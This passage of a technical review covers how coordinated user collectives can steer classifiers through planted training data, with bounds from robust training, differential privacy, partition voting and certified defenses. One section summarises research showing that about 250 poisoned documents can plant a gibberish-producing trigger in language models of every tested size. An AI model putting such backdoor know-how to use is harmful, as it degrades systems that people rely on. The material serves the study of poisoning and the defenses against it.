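DORO addresses group protection, but Li and colleagues point out that there is no proof its algorithm finds the minimiser. They also object that its theory assumes the loss has bounded moments, whereas assumptions in robust statistics are normally about the data. For estimating a mean with squared loss, DORO's guarantee implies a parameter error of order ε^(1/4), while other methods achieve ε^(3/4) under comparable assumptions.

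### One ball for both problems

The earlier *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) covers both corruption and small shifts with a single uncertainty set. It measures the distance between two distributions after removing the fraction ε of the data that would have to move farthest. The learner minimises the worst-case loss over all distributions in a class G that lie within distance ρ of the observed data. G could be, for example, the distributions with a standard deviation of at most one in every direction.

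With this class and a loss that is Lipschitz in the data, the excess loss on the clean distribution is of order ρ + √(dε), multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of the best model's loss. For d = 100 and ε = 1%, the second term is 1, but it would be 0.1 without the factor of d. Li and colleagues criticise this dependence on the dimension, but Nietert and colleagues cover many more kinds of loss, and the d in their bound becomes k if the loss depends on only k linear combinations of the data. This narrows the gap for generalised linear models, whose loss depends only on a score and a label.

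The other main criticism concerns the limit ρ = 0, where Li and colleagues prove that the worst case behaves like CVaR and gives outliers extra weight. Their proof leaves out the class G, but Nietert and colleagues include it in their definition and call such assumptions necessary for meaningful guarantees. The criticism is correct for the ball alone, or when G is so wide that it excludes almost nothing. With a narrow G, a distribution that puts too much weight on distant outliers violates the variance limit and is excluded from the set, as is one that puts that much weight on a genuine group equally far from the rest of the data.

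## Finite samples, several collectives and small absolute numbers

The bounds so far apply to a single collective whose members all follow one rule, in a population so large that sampling error can be ignored. Real platforms train on data from a finite number of users, some of whom may belong to rival collectives, and some members may follow their instructions incorrectly.

### What members can learn from their own data

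The guarantee of Hardt and colleagues depends on how common the signal is in the base data and which labels go with it. Members of a collective normally can't see other people's data, so they can't calculate the guarantee. In *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan have the n members estimate these quantities by pooling their original data before editing it. If the members are a random sample of the platform's N users, the frequencies in the pool should be close to those among the other N − n users.

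Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off an estimate from k people can be. Except with a small probability δ′, the error is at most

R(k) = √(log(1/δ′)/(2k)),

so four times as many people halve the error. The guarantee is the pointwise comparison from Hardt's theorem with an allowance for each estimate. Let p(x) be the share of the members' edited data at input x. Let D(x) be the share of their original data that has input x and the strongest rival label, minus the share that has x and the target label. Against a classifier that is optimal on the training data, the collective can count on winning x if

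(n/N) · (p(x) − 2R(n)) > ((N−n)/N) · (D(x) + 2R(n) + 2R(N−n)).

The guaranteed success is the share of the edited data whose inputs pass this test, minus small allowances for sampling error in the collective and the test set. Each input passes or fails as a whole, so the guarantee rises in steps as the collective grows.

For a classifier within total variation distance ε of optimal, the theorem requires an additional margin of ε/(1−ε). This is too small, and the correct margin is 2ε, as Battiloro and colleagues note in their 2026 paper. For example, if two labels have 60% and 40% of the mass and ε is 0.11, the lead of 0.2 exceeds the theorem's margin of about 0.12, but moving 0.11 of the mass from the first label to the second reverses their order.

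The bound also doesn't suit free text. If all edited résumés are different, p(x) is 1/n for each, which is always less than 2R(n), so the guarantee is zero at every size. Yet fewer than 100 résumés were enough in the experiment with the dash.

### The car-rating experiment

Gauthier and colleagues tested the bound on synthetic data about cars, each with 18 features and a rating of Excellent, Good, Average or Poor. Members changed 17 features to match one SUV and left only the country of manufacture unchanged, so the signal set contained five inputs, one for each country. Unlike the dash, this signal was already common, appearing in almost 7% of the base cars, and it faced strong opposition, since 63% of those cars were rated Excellent.

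The platform trained on a million cars. When members also changed the rating to Poor, the bound required about 10% of users, but just under 5% were enough in practice.

If the five countries are as common among all cars as among the SUVs in the signal set, the published label counts imply that an optimal classifier switches to Poor at a collective size of about 2% for one country and 3.9% for the other four. Most of the gap between 5% and 10% therefore comes from caution about sampling error. With 50,000 members, the allowance 2R(n) is about 0.017, while the true opposition D(x) is 0.018 for the most common country and less than 0.006 for each of the others.

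The same caution affects a collective that wants the rating Excellent. A small collective gets no guarantee, even though the classifier already predicts that rating for the entire signal set.

The paper also introduces unplanting, which aims to stop the classifier from giving the signal a certain label. The collective used data from 2,000 members to find the strongest rival label for each country, and then all its members planted that label. About 3% of users were enough to remove Excellent, although the bound again required about 10%. Unplanting needs fewer people in this dataset because, in most countries, the strongest rival trails Excellent by only about half as much as Poor does.

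If members can't change labels, Gauthier and colleagues improve the feature-only strategy by having members with labels other than the target move their data out of the signal set, so that their examples no longer weaken the signal. Even so, a collective appeared to need a majority of all users to plant the label Average or Poor.

At the same fraction of users, the guarantee was higher on larger platforms, and the paper concludes that larger platforms may be more vulnerable. For planting, however, more data only improve what members know in advance, because their strategy requires no estimates and the critical fraction for an optimal classifier stays the same. For unplanting, better estimates can also help members choose better labels and so raise the actual success rate.

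A developer would instead want an upper bound on success. Gauthier and colleagues say that the same method can produce one, but that the bound is often trivial.

### A radius that shrinks with the sample

Sample size also affects how much weight robust training can give a collective, depending on why the developer chose the radius. Protecting groups or preparing for a different population requires a fixed radius, since the group or the shift doesn't get smaller when the developer collects more data. If the radius is meant to allow for sampling error, it can shrink as ρ/n, where n is now the number of training examples and ρ is a constant.

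This rate is appropriate for the χ² ball because it keeps the margin added to the average loss at a fixed number of standard errors, whatever the sample size. With δ = ρ/n, the variance formula gives a robust loss equal to the average loss plus √ρ times the standard error of that average, √(variance/n). A ρ of 10 therefore adds about 3.2 standard errors.

With n = 10,000 and ρ = 10, the radius δ is 0.001. The share formula α + √(δα(1−α)) then limits a 1% collective to about 1.3% of the weight. At a fixed radius of 1, the limit is 10.9%.

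It helps to convert these shares into numbers of people. Under the shrinking radius, m recognisable members can have at most the weight of

m + √(ρm(1−α))

ordinary examples. For 100 members this is about 130, both in a dataset of 10,000 and in one of a million. Chance alone could have a similar effect. If 1% of the population belongs to the collective, the number of members in a random sample of 10,000 has a standard deviation of about 10, and the extra weight equals 3.2 of these standard deviations.

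With the radius fixed at 1, the same 100 members can have the weight of about 1,100 examples in a dataset of 10,000 and about 10,100 in a dataset of a million. Their share of the total weight still falls as the dataset grows, but only with the square root of its size.

The smaller radius, 0.001, provides little of the protection that motivated robust training. Covering every group of 10% requires a χ² radius of 9, which is 9,000 times as large. Even the certificate for unmanipulated data requires a radius of α/(1−α), or about 0.01 for a collective of 1%. In general, a radius of ρ/n covers the base distribution only if the collective has fewer than about ρ members, and here ρ is ten.

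### Several collectives

When several collectives edit the same dataset, the platform trains on a mixture of the base distribution and one edited distribution per collective. In their 2025 paper, Battiloro and colleagues extend Hardt's guarantee to this case with two new quantities. The first, ξ, is an upper bound on the share of any other collective's data that lands on a given collective's signal set. The second, βc, is the total size of the other collectives with the same target label as collective c. If ᾱ is the size of all collectives together and the classifier is optimal, then

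Sc ≥ 1 − ((1−ᾱ)/αc) · Δc · ξc − ((ᾱ−αc−βc)/αc) · ξ.

The second term is the opposition from ordinary data, as before, and the last is the opposition from rival collectives. Suppose two collectives each make up 1% of the data, each uses a signal that appears in one base résumé in a thousand, and Δ is 1. If neither collective's data carries the other's signal, each has a guarantee of 90%. If a fifth of each collective's data also carries the other's signal with a different label, the guarantee falls to 70%. If both use the same signal for different labels, neither has any guarantee.

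Under this formula, an ally neither lowers nor raises a collective's guarantee. If the two collectives plant the same signal with the same label, each still gets a guarantee of 90%, whereas a single collective of 2% would get 95%. The 2026 paper by Battiloro and colleagues corrects this with a finite-sample bound that adds allies' data to the collective's own at every input. Four collectives of 1% that plant the same label on the same inputs then count as one of 4%. If their signals don't overlap, each counts only as 1%. If these equally large collectives plant four different labels on the same inputs, all four lose their guarantees, except where the base data already favour a label enough.

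With three or more competing collectives, the bound can be far too pessimistic, because it adds up a collective's opponents even when they also disagree with each other. Suppose collectives of 4%, 3% and 3% each attach a different label to the same, otherwise unused mark. An optimal classifier predicts the first collective's label on every marked input, but the bound compares that collective's 4% with its opponents' combined 6% and guarantees nothing.

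### How rivals divide the weight

The limit on a collective's share also applies to the union of several collectives. In a χ² ball with δ = 1, two recognisable collectives of 1% each can together have at most 16% of the weight. This is less than twice the 10.9% that either could have alone, so they can't both reach their individual maximum.

The limit doesn't determine who gets the 16%. If the loss counts errors and the classifier is wrong only on the two collectives' examples, each collective gets 8%. If the classifier has learned the first collective's mark but not the second's, the second gets 10.9% and the first falls to 0.9%.

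When collectives have conflicting goals, one can gain weight and still fail. Suppose collectives of 1.2% and 0.8% plant different labels on the same mark, which nobody else uses. Ordinary cross-entropy training gives the larger collective's label a probability of 60%. The closed form for KL training with λ = 1 gives 55%, because the smaller collective's examples have higher losses and gain more weight. The smaller collective then holds 45% of the pair's combined weight, up from 40%, but its success rate is still zero because the other label remains more probable on every marked input.

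Battiloro and colleagues calculated their 2026 bounds for synthetic records of neighbourhood projects with 18 features and four labels. In one test, four collectives made up 40% of 500,000 records and planted labels on the same configuration of features. Their average guarantee was 97% when all four were about equally large and chose the same label, but close to zero when groups of similar size chose different labels.

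In another test, with two million records, one collective fixed 17 features and its rival fixed 13, so the rival's data were spread over more configurations. The first collective needed between 31,000 and 36,000 members to guarantee a success of 10%, almost regardless of the two collectives' combined size.

The researchers also trained real classifiers on data edited by two collectives, using synthetic records and US census data. For each dataset, they compared 30 success rates with the bound. With gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, the success rate never fell below the bound. With logistic regression, it did so twice on the synthetic data, where a linear model couldn't represent the pattern and the assumption that the classifier is near-optimal failed. These checks are useful, but only 22 of the synthetic comparisons and 21 of the census ones could have failed,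 because the bound was not above zero in the rest.

### Members who make mistakes

Karan and colleagues treat mistaken members as if they were a second collective. If α1 is the share of users who follow the rule and α2 the share who get it wrong, mistakes subtract

(α2/α1) · P2(X*) · Δ2

from the guarantee for an optimal classifier. P2(X*) is the share of the mistaken members' data that still carries the intended signal, and Δ2 is the largest lead of another label over the target in those data.

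Suppose 40% of a 1% collective make mistakes, and one base résumé in a thousand carries the signal. If the mistaken members use a different signal, they don't oppose the others, and the guarantee falls only from 90% to about 83%. If they use the right signal but all give the same wrong label, the guarantee falls to about 17%.

The résumé experiments only partly fit this formula. The 0.25% collective with a 10% error rate did better than the 0.5% collective with a 40% error rate, even though it had fewer correct members (0.225% of the data compared with 0.3%). A mistake here meant using another character and giving a random label. If the model had treated the other characters as unrelated marks, the larger collective should have done better under the formula. It seems more likely that the model learned something about odd characters in general, so the random labels weakened the planted association.

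Other results support this explanation. When mistaken members used the wrong character but the right label, the collective's success fell much less. Success was also higher when the wrong characters came from a short list rather than the model's whole vocabulary. Misplacing the right character reduced success less than using a wrong character in the right places. With more participants, the differences between these kinds of mistakes largely disappeared.

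### Counts and fractions

All the bounds on weight in a fixed ball depend on α, the collective's fraction of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where this fraction predicts influence poorly. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, generally using more text for larger models. They added a fixed number of documents meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

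The trigger worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. With each model trained on the standard amount of text for its size, the 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The fraction fell more than 20-fold without a corresponding drop in success. In fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task, the number of planted examples again mattered much more than the amount of clean data, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

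This agrees with the theory for unused signals, since more base data add no opposition to them. A real model still needs a certain number of examples to learn the pattern, and Manoj and Blum's result for linear classifiers is also a requirement on the number of examples. For a signal that ordinary people also use, opposition grows with the dataset, so the critical size remains a fraction of it. In the example where a tenth of the base résumés were copies of a stock text, the critical size for an optimal classifier is 9.1% whether the platform has ten thousand users or ten million.

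For unused signals, a limit such as "no more than 0.01% of the weight" therefore becomes weaker as the dataset grows. For the largest model in the study, it would allow more than 60 times the fraction that was sufficient. A fixed χ² radius has a similar problem, because the weight it can give a constant number of examples grows with the square root of the dataset's size when measured in ordinary examples.

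The experiments cover only simple behaviours and models much smaller than today's largest. Further training on clean data weakened one of the triggers, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether triggers survive the full process that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They also used ordinary training, so the results don't show how robust training would change the required number.

Fractions of corrupted data remain useful for measuring general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they predicted clean text. The damage was approximately proportional to αᵃ, where α is the corrupted fraction. The exponent a wasn't a whole number and changed with model size and training time.

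Halder and colleagues prove that this is unexpected for smooth problems. If the loss is analytic and the clean optimum is well determined, a small fraction α moves the parameters in proportion to α. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so the damage is generally proportional to α². In the earlier single-number example, the ERM solution moves from 0 to α and the base loss rises by α²/2, so a collective a tenth as large does a hundredth of the damage.

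To explain other exponents, they analyse a linear model with heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. The learner limits the influence of these examples. A higher limit preserves more of the information but gives the corrupted data more influence, and the best compromise depends on α. If the probability of a value above t falls as t^(−q), the exponent is q/(q+2) when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples, and 2 − 2/q when examples are far more plentiful. For q = 4, cutting the corrupted fraction to a tenth divides the damage by about 5 in the first case and by about 32 in the second. The link between this model and real language models is still a hypothesis.

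## Other limits on a collective's influence and the choices they leave

A collective with a small share of the training weight can plant a signal that nobody else uses, so limiting its weight doesn't determine what the classifier learns. Other methods limit how far changed records can move the trained model or its predictions. They differ in what they bound, how many changed records they can cover and how much they reduce accuracy.

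### Clipping and noise

To protect each person's data, differential privacy compares training on two datasets that differ in a single record. A randomised training procedure is ε-differentially private if no outcome is more than e^ε times as likely with one dataset as with the other. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. (This ε is not the classifier error in Hardt's theorem.)

For neural networks, the usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Each step has three parts:

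1. Compute the gradient of every example in the batch separately, and shorten any gradient longer than a threshold C to length C. This is clipping.
2. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC in every coordinate.
3. Divide by the batch size and take an ordinary gradient step.

Clipping works like a cap on weights. If gradients are clipped to a maximum length of C = 1, an example whose gradient has length 10 counts a tenth as much as it otherwise would. Robust training tends to do the opposite, because it gives more weight to examples with high losses, and these often have long gradients.

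Suppose a batch of 1,000 contains ten members of a collective, with C = 1 and σ = 1. Each member contributes at most 0.001 to the average gradient, and the noise in any given direction has a standard deviation of 0.001, so it can hide one person's contribution. Ten people who push in the same direction can contribute up to 0.01, which is ten times that standard deviation and easy to distinguish from the noise.

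In *Crowding Out The Noise*, Solanki and colleagues study how DP-SGD affects a collective that wants to move the model to chosen parameters θ*. Let s be the step size, m the smallest batch size, d the number of parameters and v the strength of the collective's pull, which grows with α. After T steps, with probability at least 1 − δ′, the distance to θ* is at most

(1−sv)^T · ‖θ0 − θ*‖ + (σC/m) · ((1−(1−sv)^T)/v) · (√d + √(2 log(1/δ′))),

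where θ0 is now the starting point of training. The first term shrinks as the collective pulls the model towards θ*. The second comes from the noise, and a larger collective reduces it. A higher threshold C strengthens the pull but also adds noise, so its overall effect can go either way.

The paper defines success as minus this distance, so the theorem is a lower bound on success. Stronger privacy lowers the bound, but actual success may fall much less. With a million parameters and the settings above, the noise in one step has length about 1, but it is still only about 0.001 in the one direction that matters for a mark. The bound also adds the noise from all steps as if it always pointed the same way. For a constant pull with sv = 0.01, independent noise moves the model only about a fourteenth as far in the long run.

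The theorem also assumes that the collective can produce the gradient it needs everywhere on the straight line from θ0 to θ*. Noise pushes the parameters off that line, so the assumption has to hold in a wider region.

### Private training in experiments

Solanki and colleagues trained classifiers on the résumé dataset from the dash experiment, two image collections (MNIST and CIFAR-10) and records of a bank's marketing calls. They varied ε from 1 to 15 and trained each configuration with three random seeds. The collective's members used the feature-label strategy. On all four datasets, the collective needed more members for near-perfect success when ε was smaller, but a large enough collective could still achieve it.

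Privacy also made most of the classifiers less accurate. The table shows test accuracy with C set to the median gradient length.

| Dataset | Without privacy | ε = 15 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86% | 61% | 44% |
| MNIST | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| Résumés | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Bank marketing | 82% | 82% | 80% |

On CIFAR-10, lowering the clipping threshold C raised accuracy at ε = 1 to 57%, because the noise is proportional to C. Accuracy on the résumé data is measured label by label. It hardly changes with ε, which could mean that the private models learned little beyond how common each skill is. Such a model would be hard for a collective to steer but of little use to the platform.

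The paper also models the costs of privacy. The platform's cost is a/ε for lost accuracy plus N(e^ε − 1)E for the risk to its N users, where E is the most a leak could harm one person. The collective's cost is b/ε for recruiting enough members plus αN(e^ε − 1)E for the risk to them. Each total is lowest at an intermediate ε. With 1,000 users and the constants in the paper's illustration, the optimum is about 1.5 for the platform and 3.4 for the collective. Because the constants are arbitrary, only the qualitative result matters, which is that members may prefer some privacy even though it makes their task harder.

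### From one record to a group

Differential privacy gives a useful upper bound on success only for small groups. Changing one record multiplies the probability of success by at most e^ε, so changing k records multiplies it by at most e^(kε).

Suppose the model would give the target label to 1% of marked inputs without the collective. With ε = 1, one changed record can raise this to at most 2.7%, and three can raise it to at most 20%. With five, the limit is over 99%. DP-SGD satisfies a slightly weaker definition, which adds a small probability δ to each comparison, and these additions also grow with the group. Rose and Oprea mention work that improves the analysis for groups under DP-SGD, but the noise is still designed to hide one person.

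### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A different approach limits each record's effect to a few models. Deep Partition Aggregation, introduced by Levine and Feizi, uses a fixed rule to divide the training data into k partitions, trains one classifier on each and outputs the label with the most votes. An inserted or removed record affects one partition, so it can change at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the leading label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two.

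Suppose 150 of 250 classifiers vote for "database administrator", 60 for "software developer" and 40 for other labels. The lead is 90 votes, and a tie would take at least 45 insertions or removals, so 44 cannot change the prediction. Editing a résumé counts as a removal and an insertion, because the new version may land in another partition. The certificate therefore covers 22 edited résumés. If the platform instead assigned partitions by account number, each edited résumé would stay in its partition and the certificate would cover 44.

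The guarantee holds for any input, including one with a mark the developer has never seen. When a marked résumé arrives, the platform counts the votes, and if the lead is large enough, the prediction is the same as it would have been without the collective's edits. The prediction may still be wrong, because the certificate covers only the effect of the edits.

More partitions can protect the vote against more changes to the training data, but they leave each classifier with less data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reports that on CIFAR-10 the vote was 70% accurate with 50 partitions and 56% with 250. With 20 training images inserted or removed, 19% of test images were certifiably correct with 50 partitions and 34% with 250. On MNIST, a much easier dataset, the vote was 96% accurate with 1,200 partitions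 of about 50 images each, and 62% of test images remained certifiably correct with 400 changes.

The paper's own method, Finite Aggregation, splits the data into kd small parts and trains kd classifiers, each on d parts, so every classifier still gets about 1/k of the data. A changed record can affect d classifiers, but the harm it can do depends on how they vote. Suppose d = 4, and two of the affected classifiers vote for the leading label, one for the runner-up and one for another label. The lead can fall by as many as 2 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 5 votes, whereas a bound that ignored how they vote would allow for 8. Finite Aggregation increased the certified share on CIFAR-10 by up to 3.9 percentage points, but required training 32 times as many models.

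*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every classifier chooses between the two leading labels. If 30 of the 40 other classifiers in the example choose "database administrator", its lead grows from 90 to 110. The certificate must also account for changed records that could eliminate the winner in the first round or bring in a stronger opponent. On MNIST with 500 changes, Finite Aggregation certified 32% of test images, while a version with the run-off and 16 models for each of the 1,200 partitions certified 45%.

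### Bounding everything training could reach

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) show in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* that a single model can also be certified. They keep an interval for every parameter during training. At each step, they calculate the lowest and highest gradients possible for any parameters in the current intervals and any permitted changes to n records in the batch, then widen the intervals accordingly. The final intervals contain every model that the changes could have produced, and a prediction is certified if all of these models make it. If members can submit anything, the gradients have to be clipped, since a single record could otherwise have an unlimited effect.

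The intervals can become much too wide. Suppose a single parameter θ starts at 0, all clean data are at 0, and the loss is half the squared distance between θ and a record. Each batch contains 1,000 records, ten of them changed, with gradients clipped to 1 and a step size of 0.1. The changed records can move θ by at most about 0.01, because the clean data pull it back. But the interval method combines the highest θ with the lowest gradient, although the two cannot occur together, so this pull widens the interval. After 50 steps the interval reaches from about −1.1 to 1.1.

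Sosnin and colleagues accordingly find that useful guarantees often require large batches or short training. The limit n also applies to each batch, not to the whole dataset. In one of their better results, they retrained only the last layer of a medical image classifier, in batches of 6,000, so that it could also recognize a rare eye disease. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original model's until about 600 labels per batch were wrong. On MNIST, their method never did better than Deep Partition Aggregation, but that method trained 3,000 models. Theirs usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

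Later work has tried to tighten such certificates. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to removed records and differential privacy, and computes narrower bounds with mixed-integer programming, an optimisation method that allows yes-or-no variables. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims for certificates that are sound and complete, meaning that they cover every prediction the changes cannot alter and no others.

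Exact answers are likely to remain hard to compute. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) proves that measuring how robust one prediction is to changed training labels is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The paper's method instead computes lower and upper bounds on robustness, which it can do efficiently for many public datasets.

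Members may also watch the platform's predictions and adjust their data between updates. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) derive a bound for this case in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*. For any function h of the parameters, the long-run average of the quantity the members want to increase is at most the highest possible value of the sum of that quantity and the expected change in h at the next step.

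For example, suppose an estimate θ moves a fraction s of the way towards each new data point. Ordinary points are at 0, and 1% of points come from members, who can choose any value z up to 1. With h = θ/s, the expected change in h is −θ + 0.01z. Adding θ leaves 0.01z, which is at most 0.01, so the average estimate cannot exceed 0.01, however the members react. Bose and colleagues work out such bounds for estimating a mean and for linear classifiers, and leave other models to future work.

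### One thousand members among 100,000 records

If a platform trains on 100,000 résumés, and 1,000 of them come from a collective whose mark nobody else uses, most of these guarantees become very weak.

Differential privacy with ε = 1 gives the group a guarantee of 1,000ε, which allows practically any success rate. To keep success from rising from 1% to more than 10%, ε would have to be at most 0.0023, over 400 times smaller than the strongest setting Solanki and colleagues tested. Their δ of 0.00001, accumulated across the group, would raise that 10% limit to about 14%.

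If the platform assigns partitions by account, 1,000 members can reduce a lead by 2,000 votes. With 2,000 partitions of 50 résumés, even a unanimous vote is only just enough to withstand this. If the assignment is random and members cannot influence it, several members will often share a partition, and only about 39% of the partitions will contain any members. The required lead is then about 79 percentage points, as in the earlier example of Rose and Oprea's method without noise. With 5,000 partitions of 20 résumés, a lead of 40 points is enough even under the worst assignment, but partitions that small are realistic only for tasks that a classifier can learn from 20 examples.

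Partitioning may work better in practice than its certificate guarantees. With 50 partitions, each model trains on about 20 marked résumés instead of 1,000, and in the original résumé experiment the collective needed dozens. Many of the models might therefore not learn the mark. The developer would have to test this, because 50 partitions cannot certify a prediction against more than 25 changed votes.

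**Parameter intervals.** Consider a linear model with 32 features, each equal to 1 or −1. The developer trains it for one pass in batches of 1,000, with a step size of 0.1 and every gradient coordinate clipped to 1. A batch contains ten members on average, but the developer has to allow for about 25 to be fairly sure of covering every batch. Each parameter's interval then extends at least about 0.25 in both directions, although the members' own gradients can move any one parameter by at most 0.1 in total. Intervals this wide can change the score by 8, so the certificate covers only predictions with a probability above 99.9%.

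If a weight cap keeps every example to at most five times its original weight, a collective that starts with 1% of the total weight can get at most 5%. This bound is exact and easy to enforce, but it does not limit the collective's success.

| Method | What it limits | What remains for 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy, ε = 1 | Probability of any outcome | Nothing useful beyond about three records |
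| 2,000 partitions, random assignment | Each prediction | Covers leads above about 79 points |
| Parameter intervals, one pass | Every parameter | Covers only extremely confident predictions |
| Weight cap of 5 | Share of the weight | At most 5%, but no limit on success |

The certificate for base error is still informative, because it shows that the error on unmanipulated data is at most about 1% higher, in relative terms, than the observed error. But it does not limit success with an unused mark either.

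### Adding a cap to the ball

A developer who wants robust training still has to choose a divergence and a radius, and the reason for using the ball should determine both. A shrinking χ² radius is enough to allow for sampling error. CVaR protects groups of a given size while giving the least extra weight to smaller ones.

The developer can also combine a χ² ball with a cap M on every density ratio. Each worst-case weight is then the smaller of M and (ℓ−η)+/(2λ), where η and λ again come from the dual form. The table shows the largest share for a recognisable group when δ = 1.

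| Group's share of the data | χ² ball alone | With a cap of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 40% |
| 1% | 10.9% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 3.3% | 0.5% |

In this example, the cap lowers the maximum weight only for groups below about 6% of the data. Larger groups can reach the maximum the radius allows without any example reaching five times its original weight. The cap therefore removes much of the extra weight that the χ² ball allows tiny groups, without affecting larger ones. But a genuine group of 1% loses as much potential weight as a collective of that size.

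### Logging where the weight goes

A cap applies to every example in advance. Developers can also record the weights during training, group similar examples into clusters, and compare each cluster's share of the weight with its share of the data.

This would also show the effective size of a suspected collective at each stage, which the experiments by Ben-Dov and colleagues did not measure. The log has to cover all of training, because the members' examples can lose their extra weight once the model has learned the mark. The clusters should also reflect details such as punctuation, which a model's internal representation may ignore.

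Somebody has to check whether the cluster's labels are true, because a high weight alone doesn't show that anything is wrong. If a random sample of 50 résumés from the cluster contains no false labels, we can say with 95% confidence that at most about 6% of the cluster's labels are false. If many are false, the developer can correct or remove them without reducing the weight of other small groups. Trimming by loss cannot distinguish true labels from false ones. The developer can use clean validation data to detect a planted association only if somebody adds the mark to the data.

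Collectives that use the feature-only strategy probably won't show up in the log. Their examples have true labels, so the losses on them may never be unusually high.

### Whose interests the choice serves

A wide ball helps groups with high losses but may reduce accuracy for other users. A tight cap or a vote across partitions protects clients and competitors from planted labels but also makes rare, legitimate patterns harder to learn.

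Differential privacy protects individuals, including the members of a collective, but Solanki and colleagues cite earlier findings that it can reduce accuracy for minority groups. They also warn that a platform could use privacy as a pretext for weakening collective action, although they found no specific evidence that any platform does. A platform could use robustness as a pretext in the same way.

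Whoever reviews the clusters in the weight logs still has to decide whether to intervene. The reviewers are usually the platform's staff, whose interests may conflict with those of the collective's members. The platform can limit their discretion by deciding in advance what counts as a reason to intervene. It could, for instance, remove examples with false labels but keep those that are unusual only because people coordinated them.
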